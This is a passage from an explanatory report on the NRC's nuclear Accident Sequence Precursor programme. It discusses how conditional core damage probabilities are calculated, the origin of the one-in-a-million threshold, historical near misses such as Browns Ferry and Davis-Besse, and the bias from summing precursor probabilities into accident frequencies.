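| One generator out | 89 | 3×10⁻⁵ per year | 7.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Both generators out | 5 | 1×10⁻³ per year | 1.4×10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 94 | | 2.1×10⁻⁵ |

The five days of overlap account for about 5% of the time and 65% of the risk. Leaving them out would make the result too low by a factor of almost three.

An overlap can also change the analysis of a reactor trip. The NRC describes a case in which a reactor trips and its normal cooling keeps working, so the plant never needs a backup pump. The pump fails a test 20 days later, and engineers conclude that it wouldn't have worked on the day of the trip either, so the analyst treats it as failed during the trip.

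Planned maintenance creates a risk of double counting, because the models already include some maintenance outages. In the NRC's example, a generator has a 1.48% chance of being out for tests or maintenance at any given time, or about 32 hours in three months. If it was out for 15 hours while the other generator was broken, the model already covers the overlap. If it was out for seven days during a 15-day fault in the other generator, the model doesn't cover the overlap, since it allows for only about five hours of maintenance in that time. The analyst then treats the maintenance outage as certain for the seven days and impossible for the other eight.

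### Fires, floods and earthquakes

A degraded condition adds risk through every hazard that might have required the faulty equipment, including fires, floods and earthquakes. For many years, precursor analyses mostly left out these hazards unless one had caused the event or the fault was specific to one, such as a damaged fire barrier. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all the SPAR models in December 2017 and has counted them for every degraded condition since 2018. It added high winds in 2020. The same fault can therefore have a higher ΔCDP now than it would have had in 2015, because the model covers more hazards.

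Most SPAR models omit fires and floods inside the plant, so the NRC has the analyst look for dangerous scenarios in the operator's own risk model, in its applications to change its licence, or in hazard studies from the mid-1990s. Suppose a steam-driven cooling pump is out of service. A fire that would have disabled the other high-pressure pumps could add a lot to the risk of the outage, because the plant would have depended on the broken one, but a fire that would have disabled the steam-driven pump anyway adds nothing.

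This rough judgement is reasonable given the limited information, but it is least reliable for events just below 10⁻⁶, where a small addition could change the classification.

### How certain is a single result?

Each failure rate in a SPAR model has a range of plausible values. SAPHIRE can carry these ranges through the calculation to produce a mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The NRC uses the mean to decide whether an event is a precursor. The percentiles reflect uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong exposure time or left out a way for the accident to happen. Analysts examine such assumptions by changing them one at a time and rerunning the model.

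The published summaries show little of the uncertainty in these estimates. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a single estimate, without a range, for each of the two precursors at South Texas 1, so readers can't tell how likely it is that either event belongs on the other side of its threshold.

The two worked examples give some idea of which inputs matter most:

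| Change to the example | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Second generator's failure probability rises from 0.05 to 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻³ |
| Chance of not restoring offsite power in time rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻³ |
| Crew has an even chance of repairing the first generator | 5×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Exposure time falls from 94 days to 49 | 7.7×10⁻⁶ | 4.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Both generators are out for five of the 94 days | 7.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.1×10⁻⁵ |

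Doubling any one probability in a cut set doubles that set's probability, so the most important inputs are those that could plausibly be wrong by a large factor. These are usually the common-cause adjustment, the chance of recovery and the exposure time, all of which depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

A recent correction shows how large the errors can be. Some SPAR models for sites with more than one reactor include common-cause failures that affect generators or water pumps at two reactors at once. The models used the same common-cause parameters for these failures as for failures at a single reactor. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components at different reactors. It now tells analysts to multiply those parameters by 0.1 until it has better estimates. In some past analyses, this assumption was the largest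 contributor to the calculated risk, so the same event could now have a result several times lower.

Estimates that are too low may also be more likely to go uncorrected than estimates that are too high. Results above the threshold get extra review, including by the plant's operator, which can point out equipment or repairs that the NRC overlooked. An estimate that is too low gets less review, and the operator has little reason to challenge it.

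## When did the threshold come in, and why one in a million?

The precursor programme began in 1979, but its analysts first applied the one-in-a-million cut-off to the events of 1987. Before that, they chose precursors using verbal criteria and calculated the probabilities afterwards. Later accounts of the programme explain why it introduced a cut-off, but not why it chose one in a million.

### The first risk study and the call for precursors

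The idea came from a review of WASH-1400, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power plants. The NRC asked an independent group, usually known as the Lewis Committee, to evaluate the study. In 1978 the committee concluded that the NRC should make more use of operating data when assessing reactor risk. It also warned that unidentified accident sequences might add a small amount to the total risk. It recommended that analysts use the methods of WASH-1400 to study precursors "as they occur". According to the NRC's summary, the committee also wanted the results to be peer reviewed.

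The recommendation came before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but the accident affected how the NRC carried out the recommendation. Work started at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that June. Sattison thinks the timing was unfortunate. The urgent question was how close other plants had come to a similar accident, so the programme focused on scoring individual events and paid less attention to how often each kind of precursor occurred. This focus probably helps explain why the NRC came to define precursors by conditional probability.

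Nobody had a fixed plan for the results. Minogue (1983), then director of the NRC's research office, wrote in *Interim Research Information Letter 136, Accident Sequence Precursor Program* that the objective was "purposely left vague" so that analysts could experiment.

### How the first report worked

For the 1982 report, the Oak Ridge team screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They selected an event if it met one of these conditions:

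- At least one function needed to respond to an initiating event had failed.
- More than one such function was degraded.
- An unusual initiating event had occurred, such as a total loss of offsite power.

None of these conditions includes a probability. The team reviewed 529 reports in detail and ended up with the 169 precursors.

Minarick and Kukielka scored them using two sets of generic event trees, one for each of the two main types of US reactor. Each set covered four initiating events: a loss of main feedwater, a loss of offsite power, a small leak of reactor coolant and a break in a steam line. The first two were the most likely disturbances, and the other two were limiting cases for many of the safety systems. They made separate trees for events that didn't fit any of these.

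The probabilities on the branches came mostly from the same event reports. Analysts compared the number of times a safety function had failed with an estimate of how often plants had called on it, in tests and in actual operation. They had very little data for some functions. The estimate for auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply for making steam, was based on eight events. With so few events, chance alone makes the failure rate uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction.

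The report was controversial. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, assembled a team to review it. According to Minogue, the team objected that the generic trees did not reflect the equipment plants actually had, that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the selected failures were irrelevant. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, Novak, an NRC official, told a licensing appeal board that the report was a contractor's assessment and did not represent the agency's position.

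### An earlier cut-off at one in a thousand

The 1982 report used a numerical cut-off only to choose the most serious precursors. Minarick and Kukielka classed 52 of the 169 precursors as "significant" because their probability of severe core damage was at least 10⁻³. The NRC still uses that level to define a significant precursor.

Minogue justified this cut-off by reporting that only the events above it had contributed significantly to the total risk. A few serious events can dominate such a total, since one event with a probability of 10⁻² adds as much as 10,000 events at 10⁻⁶. The same reasoning would therefore not lead to a threshold near one in a million.

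The 10⁻³ threshold stopped being useful almost immediately. Only eight events from 1980 and 1981 were above it, which Minogue thought was too few to compare with the earlier 52 or to reveal trends. A failure to scram (shut down rapidly) at Browns Ferry in June 1980 fell below the threshold. Analysts gave it a probability of about 3×10⁻⁴, partly because the reactor had scrammed successfully not long before. Minogue still considered it a precursor of considerable importance because of its implications for the reliability of shutdown systems.

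The second report, by Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), identified 58 precursors from those two years, again without setting a minimum probability. The reports on 1984 to 1986 didn't set one either.

### The events of 1987

In its report on 1987, published in 1989, the programme put an event in the main text only if its conditional core damage probability was at least 10⁻⁶. Sattison describes this as the first time the programme used a quantitative criterion to determine precursors, but he mistakenly adds "per reactor year" to the figure.

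Sources differ on how many events met the cut-off. Sattison counts 63 precursors, 33 of which met it. The abstract of Minarick and colleagues' report on 1987 gives 48 events at or above 10⁻⁶ and 16 "lesser events". The totals are almost the same, but the cut-off excluded nearly half the events in Sattison's count and a quarter in the abstract's.

The abstract still describes the lesser events as precursors, so at first the threshold mainly determined which events got full treatment. It soon became part of the definition, and the reports on later years counted only events at or above 10⁻⁶. The programme had skipped 1982 and 1983 to catch up with more recent events. When analysts returned to those years in the 1990s, they applied the new threshold. Forester and colleagues' report lists 109 precursors for the two years.

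The NRC dates the exclusion of uncomplicated reactor trips to 1988. The original screeners had already ignored trips in which nothing else went wrong, but a 1984 rule then required plants to report every trip in detail, so analysts had many more to sort. A cut-off of 10⁻⁶ alone wouldn't reliably have removed routine events, because at some plants even the NRC's standard baseline event has a higher conditional probability.

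Analysts changed how they found events at almost the same time as the threshold came in. From 1988 they read only a subset of reports, picked out by NRC staff and a computer search. For 1992 this subset was 1,022 reports, from which the programme identified 27 precursors. Copinger, Mays and colleagues (1993), who wrote up the 1992 events, warned against treating the precursors of 1988 to 1992 as consistent with those of 1984 to 1987. The effect of the threshold is therefore hard to separate from that of reading fewer reports.

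### Why one in a million?

Copinger, Mays and colleagues explain that the cut-off leaves out events of low significance so that readers can concentrate on the more important ones. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it would apply equally well to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷. Neither they nor Sattison derive 10⁻⁶ from a safety limit or from a calculation of how many precursors the NRC could acceptably miss. The NRC's current description of the programme also states the threshold without deriving it.

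The choice may have been practical. Sattison's table of the precursors from 1984 to 1986 makes it possible to work out how many would have remained under different cut-offs:

| Minimum probability | Precursors kept, 1984–86 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 48 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 92 | 31 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 | 21 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 33 | 11 |
| 10⁻³ | 5 | 2 |

The threshold may have been set at 10⁻⁶ to give a useful number of precursors, though this is a guess. A cut-off of 10⁻³ would have left almost nothing to study. At 10⁻⁶ the programme could expect about 30 precursors a year, and it found between 27 and 32 in each year from 1988 to 1992. That was enough to compare different kinds of failure, but few enough for the reports to include a description of each event, the calculation, and a diagram of the most important accident sequence. A cut-off of 10⁻⁵ would also have produced a manageable number.

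Another possibility is that the threshold came from the NRC's limits on overall risk. The agency's objective is to keep a plant's core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. A degraded condition that adds a core damage probability of 10⁻⁶ uses up 1% of what that objective allows in a year. The share depends on the baseline:

| Baseline core damage frequency | Share of one year's risk | Equivalent time in normal operation |
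|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁴ per year, the average of published plant studies in 1983 | 0.3% | 29 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ per year, the NRC's objective | 1% | 3.7 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per year, the illustrative plant used earlier | 10% | 37 days |

A typical US plant today probably lies between the last two rows, so a condition that barely qualifies as a precursor adds between 1% and 10% to the plant's yearly risk. As plants become safer, a fixed threshold of 10⁻⁶ is a larger share of their baseline risk.

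These shares make sense for degraded conditions, where the analyst has subtracted the baseline. They are harder to interpret for initiating events, because the baseline already includes the expected risk from reactor trips and power losses. Suppose a plant averages one trip a year and each trip has a CCDP of 10⁻⁶. Trips then contribute 10⁻⁶ to its yearly core damage frequency, and a year with exactly one trip is no worse than the model predicted.

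The number also matches a limit in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers permanent changes to a plant. Under the guide, the NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as very small. It normally considers increases between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ only if the plant's total frequency is below about 10⁻⁴, and it doesn't normally accept larger ones. A permanent change at the 10⁻⁶ limit would add the same core damage probability in a year as a degraded condition that just reaches the precursor threshold. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998, nine years after the report on 1987, so the threshold can't have come from it. But the match makes the threshold easier to defend now, since the NRC uses a similar amount of added risk as the lower cutoff in both cases.

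### Better models came later

When the threshold came in, the programme modelled classes of plant rather than individual plants. In the mid-1980s it had replaced the two generic sets of trees with trees for seven classes of plant, grouped by how they would respond to a disturbance. For the 1987 events it divided the plants more finely and improved the treatment of battery failure during a complete loss of AC power. It revised the classes again for 1988. According to Sattison, a very specific model leaves analysts with too few data to estimate its probabilities, while a very general one reveals little about any particular plant.

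The trees for 1992 still covered only eight classes. Copinger, Mays and colleagues cautioned that the probabilities could not be "rigorously associated" with the risk at the specific plant where an event happened. They thought the estimates were adequate for ranking, which they called the primary goal of the calculations. Tests on the 1980–81 data had shown that changing the recovery assumptions made little difference to the order of events. Those tests are less reassuring about a threshold, which is more sensitive to model error.

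The 1992 analyses were also the first that the NRC sent to plant operators for comment before publication. The operators pointed out equipment and procedures missing from the models, and the programme recalculated nearly all the potential precursors. The NRC noted that the results were somewhat lower than its earlier methods would have produced.

The threshold had already been applied to seven years of events when the programme began using plant-specific models, in its analysis of the 1994 events. It used 75 models to cover more than 100 reactors, and added fault trees for each plant's own systems. The new models also covered more initiating events, including ruptured steam generator tubes.

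Many events had no calculated probability to compare with the threshold. For 1992 the programme listed 51 potentially significant events that it considered impractical to analyse, compared with 27 precursors. They included faulty flood barriers and cables routed in ways that broke fire protection rules. Analysts could have assumed that the affected equipment was unavailable for a year, but this would have made many of the events look extremely serious without good evidence. The list shrank to 12 events for 1994 and none for 1997, although changes in how the programme selected events may explain some of the decline.

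Scoring events with a model also conflicts with one of the programme's early aims. Minogue wanted the programme to look for accident sequences that risk assessments predicted poorly or not at all, and the threshold could exclude events that would have revealed them.

### What was already in place in 1979

The programme's history suggests that a new field could begin with a verbal definition and crude models, then add a numerical threshold with experience. It might not need to settle the exact end state first. Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre, thought the 1982 selection criteria would have worked equally well if the study had been about severe damage to the fuel casing or a complete meltdown.

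But the nuclear programme already had a full risk study, WASH-1400, when it began. The study gave analysts a worked-out method, a set of accident sequences to look for, and estimates to check their own against. Many of the failure probabilities and initiating-event frequencies in the 1982 report agreed with those in WASH-1400 to within a factor of ten.

The programme also had many event reports that plants were legally required to submit. The formal requirement dated from mid-1975, and comparable reports existed for earlier years. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC stations inspectors at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Minarick and Kukielka, however, thought that differences between plants and changes in the requirements over time could have biased their selection, although they expected plants to have reported most of the serious events.

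A field without a full risk study or compulsory reporting could still collect events and ask experts to pick out the worrying ones, much as Oak Ridge did at first. But it would have far less basis for saying that an event's probability of ending in catastrophe was 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁴.

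## Has the threshold picked out the events that mattered?

The best-known near misses at US reactors all have probabilities far above one in a million, but the NRC calculated those probabilities afterwards, sometimes many years later. Analysts also couldn't calculate a probability for many events they thought might be serious, and in some years these events outnumbered the precursors.

### Near misses before Three Mile Island

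The NRC keeps a list of significant precursors, those with a probability of at least 10⁻³. About 20 of them come from the four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, including these four:

| Date | Plant | What happened | CCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | A cable fire disabled all of the unit's emergency core cooling | 4×10⁻¹ |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | A relief valve on the reactor's coolant system stuck open | 10⁻³ |
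| March 1978 | Rancho Seco, California | The reactor lost feedwater and a steam generator dried out | 3×10⁻¹ |
| April 1978 | Three Mile Island 2, Pennsylvania | Steam relief valves stayed open for about four minutes after a trip | 6×10⁻³ |

Lochbaum (2015), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, uses the Browns Ferry fire in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* to explain why an event that ended safely could have a probability as high as 0.39. The fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks through a sealed opening in a wall. In Lochbaum's account, workers fetched reels of cable from a warehouse and rigged up power for pumps that weren't emergency equipment. Nobody was required to keep that cable in stock, and the plant tested those pumps less thoroughly than its safety systems.

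At Rancho Seco, some instruments lost power and the plant lost its main feedwater. Other readings had drifted and wrongly showed plenty of water in the steam generator, so the operators were slow to open the valves for the backup supply. Crystal River, in Florida, had a similar instrument failure in February 1980. A steam generator dried out there too, and a relief valve stuck open. The operators left the emergency injection running because they decided they had too little information to justify stopping it. Operators at Three Mile Island had cut theirs eleven months earlier. The Crystal River event has a CCDP of 5×10⁻³, one-sixtieth of Rancho Seco's.

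None of these figures existed before the Three Mile Island accident. The precursor programme began a few months after it and published its first results in 1982, seven years after the Browns Ferry fire.

The Davis-Besse event is the best test of whether earlier calculations would have helped, because it was the event most like the Three Mile Island accident. A false signal closed a feedwater valve, and the water level fell in one steam generator. A relief valve then opened nine times in quick succession and stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

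The event had a CCDP of 10⁻³, a thousand times the present threshold, so a programme running in 1977 would probably have counted it. But the programme might not have given it much attention, because at least 22 other events from before the accident have higher CCDPs on the NRC's list.

The 10⁻³ figure also reflects hindsight. The 1982 study estimated the reliability of backup feedwater from eight failures, including the one at Three Mile Island. An analyst in 1977 would have had less data.

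### How firm are the high values?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that criticised the 1982 study, recalculated the values for most of the study's 52 significant events. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compared the two sets of results. INPO's values were lower in all but one case.

The largest disagreements were about recovery. For the Browns Ferry fire, the two groups used similar event trees but gave the crew very different chances of restoring what had failed:

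| Function | Chance of not restoring it, 1982 study | Chance of not restoring it, INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |

These differences multiply along the event tree. INPO put the probability of core damage below 4×10⁻³, about a hundredth of the original figure. For the event that the 1982 study ranked third, evidently Rancho Seco, the probability fell from 0.25 to less than 4×10⁻⁴, and the event dropped to sixteenth.

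How much this matters depends on the threshold. INPO gave its results as upper limits, and no more than ten of the 52 events could have stayed at or above 10⁻³ on its figures. (It didn't re-evaluate four of them.) But only one event had an upper limit below 10⁻⁶. A low threshold can therefore still include the most serious events despite large errors in their estimated probabilities, though it doesn't show how serious they were.

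Basin and colleagues thought both sets of results were reasonable for ranking. They attributed much of the difference to the two groups' outlooks, which suggests that a CCDP from this period depended partly on who calculated it.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor vessel

Davis-Besse also had the most recent significant precursor. In February 2002 its operator, FirstEnergy, inspected the nozzles where control rods pass through the head of the reactor vessel. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) describes three nozzles leaking through cracks. During the repairs, one of the nozzles came loose. Between 6 and 10 March, the company told the NRC that it had found a large cavity in the steel beside a nozzle.

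Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the head. A report published by NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, gives the depth as 6¾ inches. Only a stainless steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick remained, and it had bulged under a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole.

According to the NIRS report, NRC staff had predicted cracked nozzles and leaks at the plant, but the agency overruled them and accepted a compromise over the inspection. The company's own *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002) attributed the failure to detect the leaks earlier to inadequate inspections of the head. Neither the NRC's staff nor the company seems to have expected a cavity this large.

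The precursor programme couldn't have found the cavity, because its analysts start from conditions that someone has already discovered and reported. They might have analysed earlier signs, such as boric acid deposits, but they would have calculated a high conditional probability only if their model linked those deposits to a failure of the vessel.

Once the NRC knew about the cavity, it acted quickly without a precursor analysis. It sent an inspection team on 12 March and the next day required the company to get NRC approval before restarting the reactor. Baranowsky (2004), in *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review*, did not circulate a first version of the analysis until September 2004. The final version is dated 31 January 2005, and the NRC listed it that March, three years after the discovery.

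The resulting ΔCDP was 6×10⁻³. It covered the corroded head, the cracked nozzles, debris that could have clogged the emergency sump, and weaknesses in the high-pressure injection pumps. The last two faults made the condition more dangerous because the plant would have needed the sump and the pumps if the vessel had leaked badly.

The analysis covered only the year from February 2001, in line with the NRC's usual one-year cap. The company's investigation, as summarised by the NRC, found that the corrosion might have begun in 1996. Counting the earlier years would have raised the result, but not five- or sixfold, because the cavity was smaller and less dangerous then.

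The NRC's list has at least 50 events from US plants, seven of them at Davis-Besse. The worst of the seven, listed with a probability of 3×10⁻², was in December 1977, when a test showed that operators couldn't control either backup feedwater pump. In June 1985 the plant lost its main feedwater, and an operator's mistake cut off the backup supply as well. That event's CCDP of 10⁻² is the highest at any US plant since 1980. Sorting precursors by plant might have made a regulator more suspicious of Davis-Besse, but by 2002 the plant's previous significant event was 17 years old and had nothing to do with the vessel head.

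### Do the results come too late to be useful?

Lochbaum wrote in 2015 that the precursor programme was "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". He argued that by the time the NRC finished an analysis, the plant and the rest of the industry had already made or planned every repair. He knew of no analysis that had uncovered a problem not already identified months earlier, or that had sped up or delayed a repair.

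Davis-Besse fits this description. So does Salem 1, in New Jersey. In February 1983, the breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically failed twice within three days, and operators shut it down by hand. The event has a CCDP of 5×10⁻³, but the programme had skipped 1982 and 1983, and Sattison reports that it didn't start analysing those years until 1994.

The NRC has since become faster at these analyses and now sometimes finishes one before the plant has filed other relevant reports. It finished its analysis of the March 2024 transformer fire at Waterford by early July.

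Speed also matters less if the programme's purpose is to compare events and improve risk models, since the NRC has another procedure for deciding how to respond in the first few days. Lochbaum himself acknowledged that the calculations could give useful feedback on the models. That benefit would be easier to judge if the NRC published more examples of models or rules that changed because of a precursor analysis. In its description of the programme, the NRC lists the kinds of improvement it expects, such as better treatment of operators' recovery actions, but does not say what each one achieved.

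*The fair reward problem*, a 2019 paper on judging performance by more than outcomes, argues that nuclear regulation should take more account of how severe an accident would be, which depends on the site and the design. The NRC's programme uses core damage as its end state, so two events with the same CCDP count equally even if one plant is near a large city and has a weaker containment building. The paper still treats precursor analysis as an unusually good way to learn from near misses.

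### Events that nobody could score

For several years the programme published a list of events that were potentially significant but impractical to analyse, or that came with too little information. Sattison gives the numbers:

| Year | Precursors | Potentially significant events not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 |
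| 1993 | 16 | 19 |

Over the six years, 223 events went unanalysed, compared with 162 precursors. Nobody knows how many of the 223 would have reached 10⁻⁶. If a third had, the number of precursors would have been almost 50% higher.

The programme also excluded some events before it had a threshold. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues listed examples, with reasons, in their analysis of the events of 1980 and 1981. At Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, leaking coolant had corroded the carbon steel studs on a reactor coolant pump. If the damage had spread from stud to stud, the plant could have had a large leak. The analysts left the event out partly because no such leak had happened and partly because they couldn't estimate how likely one was.

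The cavity at Davis-Besse formed in much the same way, with leaking coolant corroding a steel part that contained the reactor's pressure. A precursor entry for Fort Calhoun wouldn't necessarily have prevented the cavity, but the case shows how a numerical method can leave out a useful warning. The analysts had identified the danger and could describe how it might develop, but they excluded it because they had no probability for it.

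Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues defended their general approach of counting actual failures and leaving out most potential ones. They thought past failures were a better guide to how likely a system was to fail. At Surry, in Virginia, workers found water in an underground fuel tank that supplied the emergency diesel generators, but the generators still worked, so the analysts didn't select the event. Their approach keeps speculation out of the data, but it works less well for slow damage, which may cause no failure until it causes a very serious one.

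The analysts checked that they had applied their criteria consistently, though this check couldn't show whether the criteria selected the right events. They reviewed a random tenth of the 1981 reports a second time and found no precursors they had missed. From this they estimated that they had identified at least 81% of the events they were looking for.

The early studies were also weak on plants that were shut down. They generally treated failures during a shutdown as if they had occurred at power, where that was plausible. According to Sattison, the programme first analysed events as shutdown events in 1990. One of the most serious precursors since then occurred in 1994 at Wolf Creek, in Kansas, while the plant was in cold shutdown. Operators carried out two incompatible operations at once and drained 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant into a storage tank. They noticed immediately and closed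 a valve. The event has a CCDP of 3×10⁻³.

As the list of unanalysed events shrank in the mid-1990s, the programme also described "interesting" events, which usually weren't precursors but revealed unusual ways for cooling to fail. It described nine in 1994 and five in 1997, when there were also five precursors. This category is a sensible addition to a threshold, since it includes events that matter because they are unfamiliar.

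### Fukushima and the hazards missing from models

The probability calculated for an event can also be far too low because the model leaves out a hazard. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency power equipment. Three reactor cores melted. The flood disabled safeguards at the same time that might otherwise have failed separately, because the water could reach all of them.

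Suppose a plant's emergency generators are in a room that a large flood would reach. Nothing has failed, so the room's location is at most a degraded condition. If such a flood comes once in 1,000 years on average and would lead to core damage half the time, the condition adds 5×10⁻⁴ to the risk in a year, or 500 times the precursor threshold. In a model without floods, it adds nothing. (These figures are illustrative.)

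US precursor analysts were poorly equipped to detect such a condition in 2011, when the NRC had not yet added earthquakes and high winds to all its models. The NRC doesn't mention floods from outside the plant among the hazards it has now added to every model.

Analysts can assess a hazard better once it has struck. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) explains that a precursor analysis represents an external event by its effects inside the plant. For example, when Hurricane David passed St. Lucie, in Florida, in September 1979, a cable fell across the lines to a transformer, offsite power failed and a diesel generator didn't start. Analysts could treat this as a loss of offsite power with a failed generator, without needing to know how often hurricanes come. The plant was shut down at the time, so they assumed a 75% chance that the event could have happened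 while the reactor was operating, and calculated a conditional probability of 3×10⁻³.

This doesn't help with a weak flood barrier that no flood has tested. In 1981, for example, protection against water flowing back through the floor drains was unavailable at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues recognised that several trains of safety equipment could have failed together, but left the event out because no flood had occurred.

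Natural hazards, most often hurricanes and high winds, caused only five of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. This is some evidence that equipment faults are the more common problem. But it is little guide to the danger from tsunamis or extreme floods, which could contribute much of the risk even if none appears in ten years of data.

### Estimating how often accidents happen

The early precursor reports also used their results to estimate the frequency of core damage across the industry. The formula is simple:

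Estimated frequency = (sum of the conditional probabilities) ÷ (reactor-years of operation)

If 100 reactor-years produced two events, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the estimate would be 0.04 ÷ 100, or 4×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues included only precursors with an initiating event. They then added an estimate for losses of feedwater. These happened more than once a year at some plants, but operators didn't usually have to report them.

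The 1982 study put the accident frequency for 1969–1979 at between 1.7×10⁻³ and 4.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year. A later recalculation gave 2.3×10⁻³, or one accident in about 430 reactor-years. For 1980–1981 the estimate was 1.6×10⁻⁴, about one-fourteenth as high. The number of precursors per reactor-year had hardly changed, but the events were less serious. The analysts warned that the estimates were very uncertain and that the fall should be read only as a sign of a downward trend.

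A few events strongly influenced the 1982 figure. The study covered 432 reactor-years and gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, since the core had been damaged. That event alone contributes 1/432, or 2.3×10⁻³. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.25, contribute another 1.5×10⁻³. Using INPO's figures, those two would contribute less than 10⁻⁵.

INPO objected to the method as well as the inputs. It questioned whether analysts could add an actual failure to probabilities of failure in sequences that had ended successfully. Others complained that the study compared its estimate with much lower figures from risk assessments of individual plants.

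Basin and colleagues replied that the simplest estimate came from counting accidents, which gave one in 432 reactor-years, or about 2×10⁻³. The precursor method used more information and gave a somewhat higher estimate, which they considered consistent with experience. But they conceded that plants had changed after many of the events, so the estimate couldn't predict future accidents. They thought it should serve as an indicator for comparing periods, and that comparing it with a risk assessment of a specific plant had "no real meaning".

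Their reply is weaker than it looks because one accident is very little data. At the 95% confidence level, it fits any constant rate between about 6×10⁻⁵ and 1.3×10⁻² per reactor-year, so a method could be wrong by a factor of ten and still agree with that one accident. The reviewers also worked for Science Applications, Inc., which had carried out much of the original study, although the company had set them up as a separate group.

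### Why the sum is too high

INPO had identified a real problem with the method. Suppose a plant has one initiating event a year and two independent safeguards, each of which fails once in ten demands. Core damage requires both to fail, so its true frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year.

Now suppose an analyst calculates a CCDP for each year's event, treating a failure of the first safeguard as certain if it occurred and giving everything else its ordinary failure probability:

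| What happens | Chance in a given year | CCDP | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard works | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The first safeguard fails | 0.1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.019 |

Over many years the analyst will estimate a frequency of 0.019, nearly twice the true value, because the analyst counts the first safeguard's failures twice. The analyst includes the failures that occur and also, for years when the safeguard works, adds the chance that it might have failed.

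The overestimate is larger if accidents that happen count as 1, as Three Mile Island did. In the example, both safeguards fail in one year out of a hundred, and giving that year a value of 1 instead of 0.1 raises the total to 0.028, almost three times the true frequency. The error grows with more safeguards in a row.

Each CCDP in the example correctly measures how much protection remained after a particular event. The only error is adding the CCDPs together and calling the total an accident frequency.

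One correction is to count each path to an accident at a single point. The analyst could add up only the events in which the first safeguard failed, at 0.1 each. These occur in one year out of ten, which gives the right answer of 0.01. Another correction is to use the records to estimate how often initiating events occur and how often each safeguard fails, and then multiply these, as in an ordinary risk assessment. This also avoids double counting, but it requires the right event tree and an estimate of the second safeguard's failure rate from cases where the first had already failed.

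Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues knew about the bias. For a case with a single safeguard, they found that the method could count up to twice as many failures as had occurred. The count for each safeguard would be between one and two times the true number, depending on how closely its failures were linked to the initiating event. A safeguard that failed far more often in real emergencies than in tests would add little double counting, because its ordinary failure rate came mostly from tests and would be low. They wrote that work was under way on an unbiased method.

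They also listed errors that would make the published frequencies too low. Plants didn't report every event, the analysts didn't examine single failures in systems with backups, and types of serious accident that had never begun, such as a large pipe break, added nothing to the sum. The estimates of failure rates could also miss links between safeguards. Summing pushed the frequencies up, but because of these other errors it is unclear whether they were too high overall.

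The next reports, on 1984 to 1986, gave no overall frequency. They grouped the precursors by probability instead.

### Two events with most of the risk

The NRC still adds up the risk from precursors in a yearly index to look for trends. From 2015 to 2024 it identified 74 precursors. Two of them, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried almost 70 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

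A count of precursors is therefore a poor measure of total risk. Preventing 36 average events from the lower group would have cut the count almost in half but the risk by less than a fifth. Preventing one of the top two events would have cut the risk by about a third while reducing the count only from 74 to 73.

The 72 events are still the main evidence about which equipment fails most often, and diesel generators and high-pressure injection systems stand out. Some of the events may also be more dangerous than calculated, because a model can leave out the most important path to an accident. But judging whether plants are getting safer requires looking at the severity of the events as well as their number.

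The NRC tested nine overlapping groups of precursors for trends over the ten years and found one trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, with a p-value of 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time even if nothing had changed. The NRC takes the lack of any significant increase as a sign that operators' risk management is effective. It could also mean there are too few events to detect a change. Only two precursors exceeded 10⁻⁴ in ten years, so a doubling of their true rate could easily go unnoticed.

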